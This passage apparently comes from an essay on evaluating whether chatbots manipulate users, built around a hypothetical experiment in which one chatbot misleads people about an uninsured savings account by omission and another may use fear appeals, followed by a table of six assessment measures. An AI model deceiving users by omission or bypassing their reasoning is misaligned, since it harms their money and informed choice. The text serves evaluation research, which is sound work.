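An evaluator who looked only at trust would rate the two chatbots equally. One who counted tactics would rate A worse, because it told frightening stories about people who lost their savings. The chatbots' claims were almost equally accurate, and they influenced people by the same amount. Only comparing people's final beliefs with the truth shows that A informed people and B misled them. The bonus shows that the false belief affected what people did.

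With 400 people per group and a standard deviation of 30 points for belief, each estimate of influence has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the chatbots' opposite effects are unlikely to be due to chance. The estimate for the bonus is less precise. If individual amounts have a standard deviation of £4, B's effect of £1.10 could be from about £0.55 to £1.65.

These results don't show that B manipulated anyone, because it might have been mistaken. Suppose B truthfully told people that a regulator supervises the bank and that the government insures most savings accounts, but never mentioned that this account is an exception. The evaluator could ask the same model, without any instructions to persuade, whether the account is insured. If it answers correctly, ignorance doesn't explain the omission. The evaluator could then tell B's users that the account is an exception and ask them again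 whether it is insured. If their belief that it is insured falls sharply, that would suggest the omission had helped sustain it.

Chatbot A's users ended up better informed and kept more money out of an uninsured account, so there is no sign of outcome harm. But if A exaggerated the danger to frighten them, it tried to bypass their reasoning, which is process harm. If the danger was real and A described it fairly, a judge that counts every appeal to fear as manipulation is wrong about A.

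Extending these results to real savings would be risky. B raised the amount people put in the account by 11% of the bonus. If they treated £5,000 of their own money the same way, they would put another £550 at risk. People may be more careful with their own savings than with a bonus, but someone making a real decision may consult the chatbot repeatedly.

### A minimum assessment

Six measures would be enough to distinguish these cases. None is sound on its own, and each faces a serious objection.

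| Measure | Strongest objection | Partial answer |
|---|---|---|
| Influence on beliefs, compared with a neutral conversation | People in experiments agree to talk about the topic, which may seldom come up in ordinary use | Report separately how often the topic arises and how far the conversation moves people |
| Accuracy of people's final beliefs | The topics that cause most concern, such as politics and personal conflicts, often have no agreed answer | Test the factual beliefs on which people's opinions depend |
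| How often the chatbot uses manipulative tactics, with and without instructions to do so | Human judges often disagree about what counts, and lists of tactics miss omissions | Publish the judges' agreement and check what the chatbot left out |
| Behaviour with something at stake | Ethical experiments can use only small stakes | Vary the stakes to see whether influence shrinks as they rise |
| Beliefs some weeks later, with and without a correction | Many people drop out, and the company may have replaced the model by then | Follow up a random subset and pay them well to return |
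| Users' ratings of trust and objectivity | Once a company collects ratings, it may train the chatbot to raise them | Use ratings to find harm that users don't notice, never as a pass mark |

The objection about accuracy is the hardest to answer. If someone asks a chatbot whether to apologise to their sister, an evaluator can't mark their final opinion right or wrong. But the evaluator can check whether the person can state the sister's likely view, or whether they have become surer without learning anything new. For a political question, evaluators can test whether people know what a policy would cost and whom it would affect.

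The evaluator can also have the same chatbot argue one side of a question to some people and the other side to others, as Costello and colleagues did with conspiracy theories. Equal influence in each direction may be harmless in a single conversation when both sides have good arguments. But if one company's chatbot advises millions of people, their opinions could depend on which side the company chose.
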